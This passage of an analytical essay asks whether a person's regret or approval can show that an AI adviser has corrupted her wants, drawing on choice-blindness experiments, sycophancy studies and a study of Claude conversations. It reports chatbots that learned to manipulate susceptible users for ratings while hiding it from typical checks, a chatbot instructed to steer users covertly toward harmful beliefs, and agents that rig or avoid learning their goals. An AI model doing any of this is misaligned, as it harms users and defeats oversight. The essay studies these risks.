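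Chen and Risen then tested the idea by having some people do both rounds of rating before they chose. The ratings still spread in favour of the item people later picked, so the choice can't have caused that spread.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's theorem is wrong as stated, though a version of it can be saved. They also point out that ratings spread even after blind choices, which reveal nothing about people's tastes because people don't know which item they are picking. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of experiments designed to avoid the statistical problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

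Some researchers doubt that choosing something changes how much people like it. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment in which people compared the items directly, and it found no evidence that choosing had changed their preferences. *Does choice change preferences?* lists weaknesses in the earlier literature, such as unreliable measures of preference, choices with nothing at stake, and deception of participants. The meta-analysis is the best evidence that the effect is real, but the traditional experiments probably exaggerated its size.

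Chen and Risen's objection partly supports using approval as evidence. A woman who is pleased with her choice a year later may be pleased because she preferred that option from the start, and her choice reflected that preference. The experiments also concern options that people like about equally, where picking the other one would have been no great mistake. They give much less reason to think that people talk themselves into liking something they would otherwise have hated. For the charity head, the greater risk is that small changes add up. If she finds the first few close calls easier to leave to the adviser, and likes delegating slightly more after each one, her preferences could change a great deal without her ever making a choice that looked wrong.

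### When the question comes

Regret also changes with time. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people tend to regret an action more than a failure to act when both turn out equally badly. But in 1995 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, who had asked people to recall regrets from their own lives, concluded that bad actions hurt more at first, while missed chances cause more regret in the long run.

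Suppose the charity head's regret over dismissing the manager starts at 8 out of 10 and halves every three months. Her regret over never having learned to run the budget herself starts at 2 and grows by a quarter of a point each month. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Gilovich and Medvec described.

| Months later | Regret about the dismissal | Regret about the budget |
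|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

A machine that asked her in the first three months would identify the dismissal as her main mistake, but one that asked at six months or a year would pick the budget. The facts about both decisions stay the same, and neither time is obviously the right one to ask. Her early answer may come from shock, and in her later one she may be comparing her real year with an imaginary one in which she learned accounting easily and never got bored.

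A year of delegating decisions can count as an action, because the person handed them over, or as an omission, because she didn't take them back. If people regret omissions more as time passes, she might feel fine about delegating after a month but regret it a great deal after five years, even if she learns nothing new in between.

Sharma and colleagues could detect only regret that users voiced in the same conversation, so their study was more likely to detect regretted actions than regretted omissions. It would nearly always miss a user who wishes two years later that he had written to his sister in his own words.

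### Asking better questions

Knowing the result affects how people judge a decision even when they try to ignore it, so the best time to judge a decision is before the result is known. The adviser could have the charity head write down what she knows, what she expects, and why she is choosing as she is. Rereading the note a year later, before answering, would make it harder for her to misremember how likely the bad result had seemed. A trustee who hadn't heard what happened could also read it and judge the reasoning alone.

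After a decision, the machine should ask the person about the decision and its result separately, even when she left the decision to somebody else. Two questions can distinguish some cases that a single question about regret would mix together.

| Given what she knew, would she decide the same way? | Is she sorry about the result? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bad luck |
| No | Yes | A mistake, or a sound decision that she now judges by its result |
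| No | No | A mistake that happened to turn out well |
| Yes | No | A sound decision, or a mistake she has grown used to |

The first and third rows deserve the most trust because in both her judgment goes against the result. If she says that closing the shelter was reckless even though everyone found a bed, the good result can't be what made her think so. In the second and fourth rows, her judgment agrees with the result, and the machine would have to go back to the note to tell whether the result produced her judgment.

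It also makes sense to choose several dates in advance, at least one while she can still change her mind and one much later, and to ask her each time about things she didn't do. A change in her answers is worth investigating, but it doesn't show which answer was right. She may have learned something by the later date, or only got used to a decision she could no longer undo.

The machine should record her feelings and her judgments separately. A feeling can come before she has any argument for it, as Emily's restlessness did in Arpaly's example of the unhappy chemistry student, so it is a good reason to reconsider a decision. But the strength of her regret is a poor measure of how bad the decision was, since regret can be strong because the loss is recent, the choice is still open, or she blames herself easily. If she gives reasons for her judgment of the decision, other people can check them.

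## Whether influence can produce the endorsement too

Asking a person for her reasons helps only if she gives the reasons she acted on. Psychologists at Lund University have repeatedly got people to give sincere reasons for choices they never made and opinions they never stated. These experiments are the clearest evidence that someone can plant an attitude in a person and have her defend it as her own.

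An adviser might get the charity head to approve of a particular decision, such as closing a shelter. It might change what she wants and leave her approving of the new want. Or it might change her second-order desires, so that she no longer wishes she wanted to decide for herself. The evidence that influence can do this is strong for decisions, weaker for wants and very thin for second-order desires.

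### The swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

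People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) on the spot, and at most 26% when swaps they reported in an interview afterwards are included. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but even people who had unlimited time and chose between two quite different faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps on the spot.

Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped then compared the explanations, and found that people defended the face they had rejected with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the one they had picked. Some people cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so it can't have been their reason for choosing. Others cited a feature that only their original choice had, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.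 Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that in earlier studies, when the option people had chosen was swapped for another, they came to like the replacement more within seconds. People may talk themselves into liking what they chose, but here they seem to have done so with something they had turned down.

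This is strong evidence that someone can make a person approve of a choice, and researchers have found the effect with tastes, smells and opinions as well as faces. But the choice had no consequences, and people had no reason to suspect a trick. The charity head would notice if the wrong shelter closed, but she might not notice if the adviser gave her a false account of her reasons for closing a shelter.

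### Arguing for the opposite view

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a similar trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. The experimenter asked everyone to read out and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

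People corrected about 47% of the reversals, usually because they thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of them accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unambiguously for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with stronger views on an issue, as shown by more extreme ratings, were more likely to notice a reversal, but even at the very ends of the scale they missed almost a third. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

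*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on political attitudes, run shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election. The experimenter asked people how they meant to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions differed. For 113 people, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over their answers, altering an average of 6.8 answers per person. These people each had to explain about four of the altered answers, and they corrected 22% of those. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

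That 92% is less surprising than it sounds because, as Hall and colleagues point out, anyone who accepts the answers more or less has to accept their sum. The effect on voting intention matters more. People marked their intention on a 100-millimetre line before and after, and they moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the side that their altered answers favoured, compared with 1.7 millimetres in a group of 47 whose answers were unaltered. The effect size was $r = 0.35$, usually considered medium. One person in ten switched firmly from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from a clear preference to undecided. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% were open to changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after.

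Many people did not change their vote in response to the false total, and about half of them said they were ignoring it because of their ideology or how they had voted before. This fits Watson's point that a person can reject a value only from the standpoint of other values she keeps. The experimenter had altered some of these people's answers but not their memory of past elections, so they still had something to judge the total by.

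These detection rates also show how much a person's acceptance of an answer is worth as evidence. Let $d$ be the share of alterations that people notice, and assume that they always accept answers that really are theirs. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{altered})} = \frac{1}{1-d}$$

and the odds that an answer is genuine rise by this factor when the person accepts it.

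| What the researchers altered | Share of alterations noticed | Factor by which acceptance raises the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | At most 26% | At most 1.35 |
| Moral answers | 47% | 1.9 |
| Political answers | 22% | 1.3 |

If someone had altered half of a person's moral answers, her accepting one of them would raise the chance that it was genuine from 50% to only about 65%. Most of the time nobody is altering anything, and a person who says she holds an opinion almost certainly does. Her word is much weaker evidence when there is a serious reason to suspect interference, which is when a machine would most need to rely on it.

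Asking her how sure she is may not help. In the political survey, people who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views missed as many alterations as everyone else.

### How long the altered attitudes last

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether accepting an altered answer changes a person's opinion or is only a way to avoid an awkward conversation. In two experiments, the first with 140 people, they altered people's answers about political issues, then asked for their opinions again later in the session and a week later. The opinions were still shifted toward the false answers, and more so among people who had given arguments for the altered answer than among those who had only confirmed it. Strandberg likewise concludes in a doctoral thesis, *The malleability of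 political attitudes*, that making up reasons is an important part of how the attitudes change.

Asking people for reasons can therefore do harm. If the charity head made a decision herself, asking why she made it helps others check her judgment. But if the adviser has wrongly told her that she always hated dealing with staff, asking her to explain why may lead her to actually dislike it.

Other studies found weaker effects. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran the procedure in Argentina, face to face and online, and found no change in how people intended to vote. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily", which is a more cautious claim about duration than the Swedish work makes.

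The Argentine study also found that people were less confident in their altered answers than in their untouched ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception". If it is real, some trace of the original opinion survives, and an unexplained drop in confidence could be a warning sign. But the Swedish results don't support it. People sounded no less certain to raters when defending a photograph they hadn't chosen, and Hall and colleagues report that in an earlier study of jam and tea, people were as confident in swapped choices as in real ones.

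Together, these studies give moderate evidence that influence can change what a person wants and leave her approving of the result. A week is long enough to rule out mere politeness, but nobody followed the participants for a year. They also believed the altered opinion had been theirs all along, so they weren't approving of a change, whereas the charity head knows she used to argue with the adviser and now defers to it. To win her approval the same way, the adviser would have to persuade her that she hadn't really changed, perhaps by telling her she had complained about hard decisions from the start. It could do this fairly easily if it kept the only record of their conversations.

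### People who left new religious movements

Former members of new religious movements are more like the charity head in this respect. They know that they changed, the change often lasted for years, and they have since had time to think about it. If the movement's influence had corrupted their judgment as well as their wants, leaving might have restored their judgment, and we could then expect them to condemn what the movement did to them.

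Some former members of controversial religious movements say they were brainwashed, but two sociological studies from the early 1980s suggest that this verdict depends on how a person left. Stuart Wright interviewed people who had left such movements on their own. Most thought they had learned something from the experience, and few said they had been brainwashed. Trudy Solomon surveyed former members of the Unification Church. Some had gone through deprogramming, in which relatives hire someone to argue a member out of the group, sometimes after seizing them by force. They were more likely to explain their membership as brainwashing, as were those who had been in contact with organisations that campaigned against cults.

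This has at least three possible explanations. Deprogrammers may have helped people see what the movement had done to them. Or they may have taught people a story about brainwashing, in which case the regret is as much a product of influence as the devotion was. Or relatives may have been most likely to hire a deprogrammer for the members the movement had affected worst, and these members would have been bitter however they left. The studies didn't randomly assign members to a way of leaving, so they can't separate these explanations.

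The same problem affects who ends up in a study. Suppose 1,000 people leave a movement, 900 on their own and 100 because deprogrammers removed them. If 10% of the first group and 80% of the second say the movement brainwashed them, that is 170 people, or 17% of everyone who left. A researcher who finds interviewees through a deprogrammer's contacts will hear it from about 80% of them, while one who looks for people who left on their own will hear it from about 10%. Neither researcher hears from people still in the movement, most of whom presumably approve of it.

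More charitably, many of the people who walked out may have been right that the years were worthwhile, because they gained friends and learned what they believed. But they may also be glad for the reason Harman gives, that they have become people who can't wish their past away. The studies therefore give little direct evidence that movements produce their members' approval. They are better evidence that the people someone talks to after an influence ends can shape her verdict on it. If the charity head leaves her adviser because a worried trustee persuades her to, the trustee may be partly responsible for her regret.

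### Regret and approval among Claude users

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to observing an AI's influence produce a user's approval of that influence. The researchers rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They also had a language model search for signs that this had happened, using a different rule for each kind of harm.

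An action qualified only if the model found evidence that the user had taken it because of the AI and then regretted or disowned it. General regret, such as "I'm so stupid", wasn't enough. The user had to regret having put the AI's judgment above their own, feel that the AI had compromised their agency, or recognise that they had acted because of its guidance. People who sent messages that Claude had drafted and then said "it wasn't me" met this standard.

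For beliefs, the model needed evidence that the AI had led the user to hold or deepen a false belief, such as the user saying they were now convinced or acting on the belief. The user didn't have to regret anything. For values, the user had to have taken on a value from the AI and later rejected it because the AI had influenced them.

| What the AI distorted | Did the user have to express regret or disown it? | Share of conversations | Thumbs-up rate in users' feedback |
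|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | No | 0.048% | Above average |
| Actions | Yes | 0.018% | Well below average |
| Values | Yes | None found | Well below average |

The shares amount to roughly 720 and 270 conversations out of 1.5 million. The ratings come from a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, about 80% of them with a thumbs-up.

Users who adopted false beliefs approved of their conversations more than average, while users who acted on the AI's advice and regretted it approved much less. The groups differ mainly in whether the person had come to regret anything. The rules put someone in the action group only if they were unhappy about what they had done, so a low rating was almost guaranteed, and Sharma and colleagues give the same explanation. Many of the people with false beliefs had also acted, some by ending relationships or sending confrontational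 messages, and most still believed what the AI had confirmed. The ratings therefore don't show that people recognize bad advice once they act on it.

Approval from the people with false beliefs is the better evidence of capture. These users rated the conversations highly, and according to the model, the AI had helped to produce or strengthen their beliefs. Conversations most often put people's grasp of reality at risk through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright fabrication. Users typically brought a suspicion, asked whether they were right, and built on the answer when Claude agreed. Many may have arrived wanting that agreement, so it is hard to say how much of their approval the AI created.

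A more serious problem with the rule for values is that a person whose values the AI had changed completely, and who was happy with the change, could never satisfy it. The model is instructed to class a user who thinks about the AI's view, adopts it and feels that it represents her own values as a case of genuine moral learning. Both the charity head whom the adviser flattered and the one who learned from her records would fit that description. Finding no distorted values in 1.5 million conversations is therefore about what we should expect, whether capture is common or rare. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that capture doesn't happen.

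The sorting is also approximate. The researchers report that the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a rating that was off by one still counted as agreement. A thumbs-up applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that challenged them.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

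Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing who receives the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss real conflicts in their lives with a chatbot. According to Sharma and colleagues, those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

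Someone worried about captured endorsement would predict this pattern. The chatbot changed how people judged their own side of a quarrel, and they approved of the chatbot. Since Cheng and colleagues decided who got which version, the flattery must have caused the difference. But they measured what people said they intended to do after a short exchange, and some of those people may have apologised later anyway.

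People can also notice flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users described proposing a business idea they knew was bad, which the chatbot approved. Others pretended to be someone else, gave the same prompt to a rival chatbot, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they rephrased the question. All of them compared the chatbot's praise with something outside the conversation, rather than asking themselves whether they felt flattered. People who never noticed flattery had no reason to post about it, so the forum can't show how common detection is.

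Some of these users wanted the flattery. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers for emotional support. A lonely man who knows that the chatbot praises everyone, and finds it comforting anyway, would pass Christman's test, because he sees the influence working and doesn't resist it. His approval of the comfort seems genuine, but if the praise also convinces him that his friends are against him, his approval of that belief may not be.

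### Training on approval

Training could produce a chatbot that captures approval without anyone designing it to. In their 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only about 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. An average rating, or a check on typical users, could easily miss such behaviour.

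The users in that study were language models, so it shows what training will exploit if people's approval can be manufactured, but it doesn't show that people's approval can be manufactured. The study also simplifies how companies now train chatbots. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers still rely on human feedback but combine it with other material, including synthetic data based on written principles like those in Claude's constitution.

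Their own study tests something closer to current practice. They wrote prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgment, such as a request to be told what to do, and kept the 360 that worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each. The researchers then took a random few of these answers and picked the one scored highest by a preference model, which stands in for human raters. Picking from a larger number selects more strongly for answers the preference model scores highly, much as longer training would. If the model gave disempowering answers higher scores, they should have been picked more often as the number grew.

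The share of disempowering answers stayed about the same, although a hypothetical preference model that always avoided such answers, or one that always chose them, could have changed it a lot. The actual preference model rated these answers lower than users' thumbs-up ratings might have suggested, but it didn't make them rarer either. The test used artificial prompts, and the language model that judged the answers sometimes treated nearly identical ones differently. The result makes the 2024 finding look less like a description of what ordinary training does today, but it gives no assurance about a system that learns directly from one person's approval over a year, as the charity head's adviser might.

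### Changing what a person wishes she wanted

There is much less research on whether influence can also change second-order desires. None of the choice-blindness experiments described above altered an answer about what people wished they wanted. Hall and colleagues mention that people's judgments about their own attitudes, such as how certain they are of them, might also be reversible, but they didn't test this.

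The closest experimental evidence is about how people see themselves. The American voters received false feedback that presented them as open-minded, and they came to see themselves as more open to the other side. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that the result might have been different if the researchers had called the same answers "wishy-washy". The charity head's adviser also describes a change in flattering terms when it calls her mature for delegating. Someone who likes being mature may then stop wishing that she wanted to decide for herself. Praise could plausibly change a second-order desire in this way, but the experiment didn't test that.

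Everyday life leaves little doubt that other people can shape second-order desires over a long time. Someone taught Watson's unhappy man to be ashamed of his sexuality, and Huckleberry Finn's society taught him to be ashamed of his sympathy for Jim. But those lessons began in childhood, and an adult's second-order desires may be harder to change, as Ashton and Franklin expect.

Some of the Claude conversations support this. One group of users who were severely dependent on the AI kept coming back compulsively even though they had said they intended to act independently. The influence had changed what they did without removing their wish to do otherwise. But this evidence is also selective, because a user who had stopped wishing to be independent would not have stated that intention and so wouldn't have stood out in this way.

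An experiment could test this. Researchers could ask people whether they wish they relied less on their phones or on an AI adviser, secretly reverse some of the answers, ask people to explain the answers they are shown, and question them again a month later. They would also need to offer a tool such as the phone limits that Allcott and colleagues used, because a person might repeat a planted wish without being willing to act on it. If people whose wish to rely less had been reversed declined the tool, while a comparison group with the same wish and unaltered answers accepted it, that would be good evidence that the researchers had changed a second-order desire.

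## What an AI can infer when endorsement may be captured

Researchers who secretly reverse people's answers know which answers they reversed, but an AI that meets the charity head after her year with the adviser has no such record. She wants to delegate, is glad she wants to, and doesn't wish she wanted anything else. The AI has to work out whether she wants this because she learned something or because the adviser shaped her.

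### Two histories, one verdict

Let $V$ be everything she tells the AI about her want, including regrets, second-order desires and considered judgments. Let $C$ mean that the want is corrupted and $S$ that it is sound. By the same rule that relates regret to mistakes, her answers multiply the odds of corruption by $P(V \mid C)/P(V \mid S)$. If she would be equally likely to say these things after honest growth and after full capture, this ratio is 1 and the AI's odds don't change. Asking her more questions doesn't help, because the ratio is also 1 for each new answer.

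This holds only for complete capture. If an influence leaves some of her judgment intact, questions might still reveal a difference. Where capture is complete, the AI needs either facts about how she came to be glad, such as a log of her conversations, or some further assumption about her. The normative assumption that regret reveals values won't work, because it depends on nobody having tampered with her regret.

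A similar problem arises for people whose moral judgments drift. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) observes that some methods of learning preferences give a person's latest choices more weight, which suits somebody who has reached a better view on reflection. Other methods treat the variation as noise and try to filter it out. A developer can't choose between them without knowing what causes the drift, and a gradual shift may be legitimate. In the charity head's case, giving her latest choices the most weight would favour the ones the adviser had the longest time to shape.

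### How capture can reverse the meaning of regret

A hypothetical example illustrates how much an AI can lose by overlooking capture. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have a corrupted want and 900 have a sound one. The chance of corruption is therefore 10% before anyone says anything. Regret follows 60% of the corrupted wants and 15% of the sound ones.

Of the 195 people who express regret, 60 have corrupted wants, or about 31%. Of the 805 who don't, 40 have corrupted wants, or about 5%. In this example, regret is a warning sign and its absence is reassuring.

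If the influence also captures people's verdicts, so that only 5% of those with corrupted wants express regret, then five people with corrupted wants express it, along with the same 135 people with uncorrupted wants as before. The chance that someone who expresses regret has corrupted wants drops to about 4%. Of the 860 people who express no regret, 95, or about 11%, have corrupted wants.

| Share of corrupted wants with captured verdicts | Regret among the corrupted | Chance of corruption if she regrets | Chance if she doesn't |
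|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 31% | 5% |
| Half | 32.5% | 19% | 8% |
| All | 5% | 4% | 11% |

In the bottom row, regret is evidence that a want is uncorrupted, because the people who can still regret are mostly the ones nobody has influenced. Regret switches from evidence of corruption to evidence against it when about 82% of the corrupted wants have captured verdicts. At that point it is equally common for corrupted and uncorrupted wants, so it carries no information.

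The bottom row doesn't justify suspecting contented people, though. Even with total capture, 89% of those who feel no regret have sound wants. Capture mostly removes the reassurance an AI could otherwise take from a lack of regret, and gives it very little reason for alarm.

An AI would also like to know which row it is in, and surveying more people may not tell it. Let $p$ be the share of people with corrupted wants and $c$ the share of those whose verdicts are captured. With these rates, the share of everybody who expresses regret is

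$$0.15 + p\,(0.45 - 0.55c)$$

If a survey of a million people finds that 15% have regrets, the result would fit either of two possibilities: nobody's wants are corrupted, or half of the people have corrupted wants and 82% of that half have captured verdicts. The studies of choice blindness and chatbots showed that nobody has a good estimate of how common capture is.

### Asking before the influence begins

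The obvious way to get a judgment that the adviser hasn't influenced is to ask for it before the adviser starts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. In one version, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging healthy habits. She ends up truly content with eating badly, and her original instruction is the only remaining evidence that she once objected.

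The instruction doesn't prove that the later Alice is wrong. Her doctor may have told her that she no longer needs the diet.

A record of which changes someone would accept is more useful than a record of what she used to want. Before the adviser starts, the charity head could write that she would happily hand over staffing if the adviser's choices turned out better than hers in seven cases out of ten. She could add that she would object if the adviser won her over with compliments. A year later, a trustee can compare the note with the adviser's results and the conversation log. This is a fair answer to the indistinguishability argument, because the trustee now judges the process by the charity head's own standard.

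She has to write the note before the influence began, however, and there may be no such time. An earlier employer, her friends and any previous adviser would already have influenced her by the time she wrote it. The trustee also has to keep the note somewhere the adviser can't edit it. She may also have failed to anticipate some kinds of influence. If the adviser never compliments her but frightens her with stories of charities that went bankrupt, her note won't cover this, and the trustee has to guess what she would have written.

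### People who never used the adviser

Randomly withholding an influence from some people is the standard way to find out what it does. Suppose researchers randomly divide 300 charity heads into three groups. The first group gets no adviser, the second gets an adviser that only shows them records of past decisions, and the third gets one that also praises them for delegating. After a year, 20% of the first group want to delegate, compared with 45% of the second and 70% of the third.

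The praise then accounts for 25 percentage points. If it discouraged nobody from delegating, 25 of every 70 delegators in the last group, or about 36%, would not have wanted to delegate without it. Asking the delegators how glad they are could not have revealed this.

But the result is a rate for a group, so the AI can't tell whether the woman it serves is among the 25 or the other 45. The experiment also doesn't show whether praise corrupted the 25. A timid manager may have needed encouragement to act on what the records plainly showed, and she might have good reason to thank the adviser for it.

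The comparison gets harder as more charities use advisers. Once most do, the people without one will be unusual, and they will pick up attitudes from colleagues who have one. The measured difference would then shrink even if the advisers influenced people as strongly as before.

### Asking again after disclosure

An AI could instead reveal the influence to the person and see whether they still endorse the want. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a form of disclosure on 488 people in the United States. Each participant asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful belief without revealing this aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

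Everyone exchanged between seven and ten messages with the same chatbot. After its third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a label on every reply that used a manipulative tactic, including the earlier ones. They could click to see which phrase used the tactic and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat window.

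On a scale from 0 to 100, the unwarned group moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while the warned group moved 3.3. This is good evidence that telling people about an influence while it is happening can weaken it.

Whether disclosure can undo an influence afterwards is a different matter, and it is the one that matters for the charity head. At the end, Smith and colleagues told both groups that the chatbot had been manipulating them and what its hidden aim was. They then asked again about the advice, but not about the belief. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

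| Rating of the advice | Unwarned, before the reveal | Unwarned, after | Warned, before the reveal | Warned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The unwarned group thought less of the advice once they learned about the tricks, but they still rated it more highly than the warned group did and were more inclined to act on it. Some of the approval they formed in a single conversation of at most ten messages seems to have survived the disclosure. Alternatively, the warned group may have rated the advice lower because they saw each trick labelled as it happened, which gave them more reasons to distrust it. In either case, endorsement that survives disclosure isn't necessarily sound.

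An endorsement that collapses after a warning is also hard to interpret. Everybody in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we can't tell from the results how the same warnings would have affected people's trust in honest advice. If people abandon good advice just as readily after a warning, the collapse is evidence of the warning's effect rather than of manipulation. Testing the warnings on a group that talked to an honest chatbot would settle this, and an AI using disclosure as a test needs to know the answer.

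It also needs to know what to disclose. In the experiment, the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the labels came from that plan, but real manipulators won't supply one. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement scored between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model did the same task, and its agreement with them scored at most 0.11. Anyone reading a year of the charity head's conversations would face the same difficulty repeatedly.

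Switching the adviser off for three months avoids the labelling problem, but whatever the charity head then says is ambiguous. She might miss the adviser because she had grown dependent on it, or because it was better at budgets.

### Signals that the influence reaches unequally

If an adviser has shaped some signs of a person's state more than others, a machine can look for places where those signs disagree. Agreement among her attitudes is much weaker evidence than it seems. As an example, we can take the middle row of the table, where half of the corrupted wants come with captured verdicts, and have the machine ask about second-order desires as well as regret. For simplicity, we assume that each question has the same rates as regret did, and that the answers are independent once we know whether her want is corrupted and her verdict captured.

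If she has no regrets, the chance of corruption falls from 10% to 8.1%. If she also has no wish to change what she wants, it falls only a little further, to 7.6%, because an adviser that has suppressed her regret has probably suppressed that wish too. An AI that overlooked the possibility of capture would lower its estimate from 10% to 5.0% and then to 2.4%, wrongly treating her consistency as strong evidence that her wants are uncorrupted.

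The contented charity head's ability to read a budget is better evidence, because compliments can't maintain a skill. Suppose that, regardless of how they feel about delegating, half of people with corrupted wants fail a budgeting test and a tenth of people with sound wants do. If she fails it, the chance that her wants are corrupted rises from 7.6% to 29%.

In Smith and colleagues' results, the signals moved unequally. The two groups differed by 0.84 standard deviations in how far they trusted the chatbot's intentions, but by only 0.52 in whether they planned to act on its advice. Their confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points out of 100 in both groups. Monitoring confidence alone would therefore not have distinguished the people the chatbot had moved by 15 points from those it had moved by 3.

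Using a budgeting test this way requires a view about what losing the skill means, and that view again depends on a standard outside her attitudes. Many people knowingly let a skill go because they have better things to do, and a want isn't corrupted just because it made someone rusty.

To be reliable, a combined measure must also be secret, or at least independent of the adviser's training. If the developer rewards the adviser for keeping the measure low, the adviser may learn to coach the charity head to pass one budgeting test a year while she remains unable to run the charity.

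### Learning that the AI can't steer

Designers can also try to remove the AI's incentive to influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The reward for success is 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

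If the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask and learns nothing from the answer. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. If the parents agree and the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable.

In symbols, let $R$ be a possible reward function, $h$ the full history of what the machine did and saw, and $\mu$ a possible state of the surrounding world. A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ links worlds to goals, and

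$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The machine uses the history only as evidence about which world it is in. It cannot change what the right goal is, so it gains nothing by asking leading questions.

A weaker condition is that the machine can't shift the goal on average. For every policy $\pi$ that it might follow, the expected reward function has to be the same:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R \ \text{ does not depend on } \pi$$

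Armstrong and colleagues call this unriggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. In their chess example, a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal is for its own side to lose. The chance that its goal is a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The machine swaps anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

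In the paper's simulations, an agent moved around a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. The correct goal was whatever the mother would say. When both parents would have said doctor, the ordinary agent avoided them both. Its goal stayed an even mixture of the two careers as long as it didn't ask, so it took the money and scored 4.9 points by its own measure. By the correct goal it scored −0.1, while an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. An adviser that found it easier to run the charity alone could behave the same way by never asking the charity head whether she would like her decisions back.

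Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate the method with an envelope. If a machine is told to pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect the goal. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If it is told to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the machine on, it again can't affect the goal, because writing on the paper wouldn't change what would have been there if the machine had stayed off.

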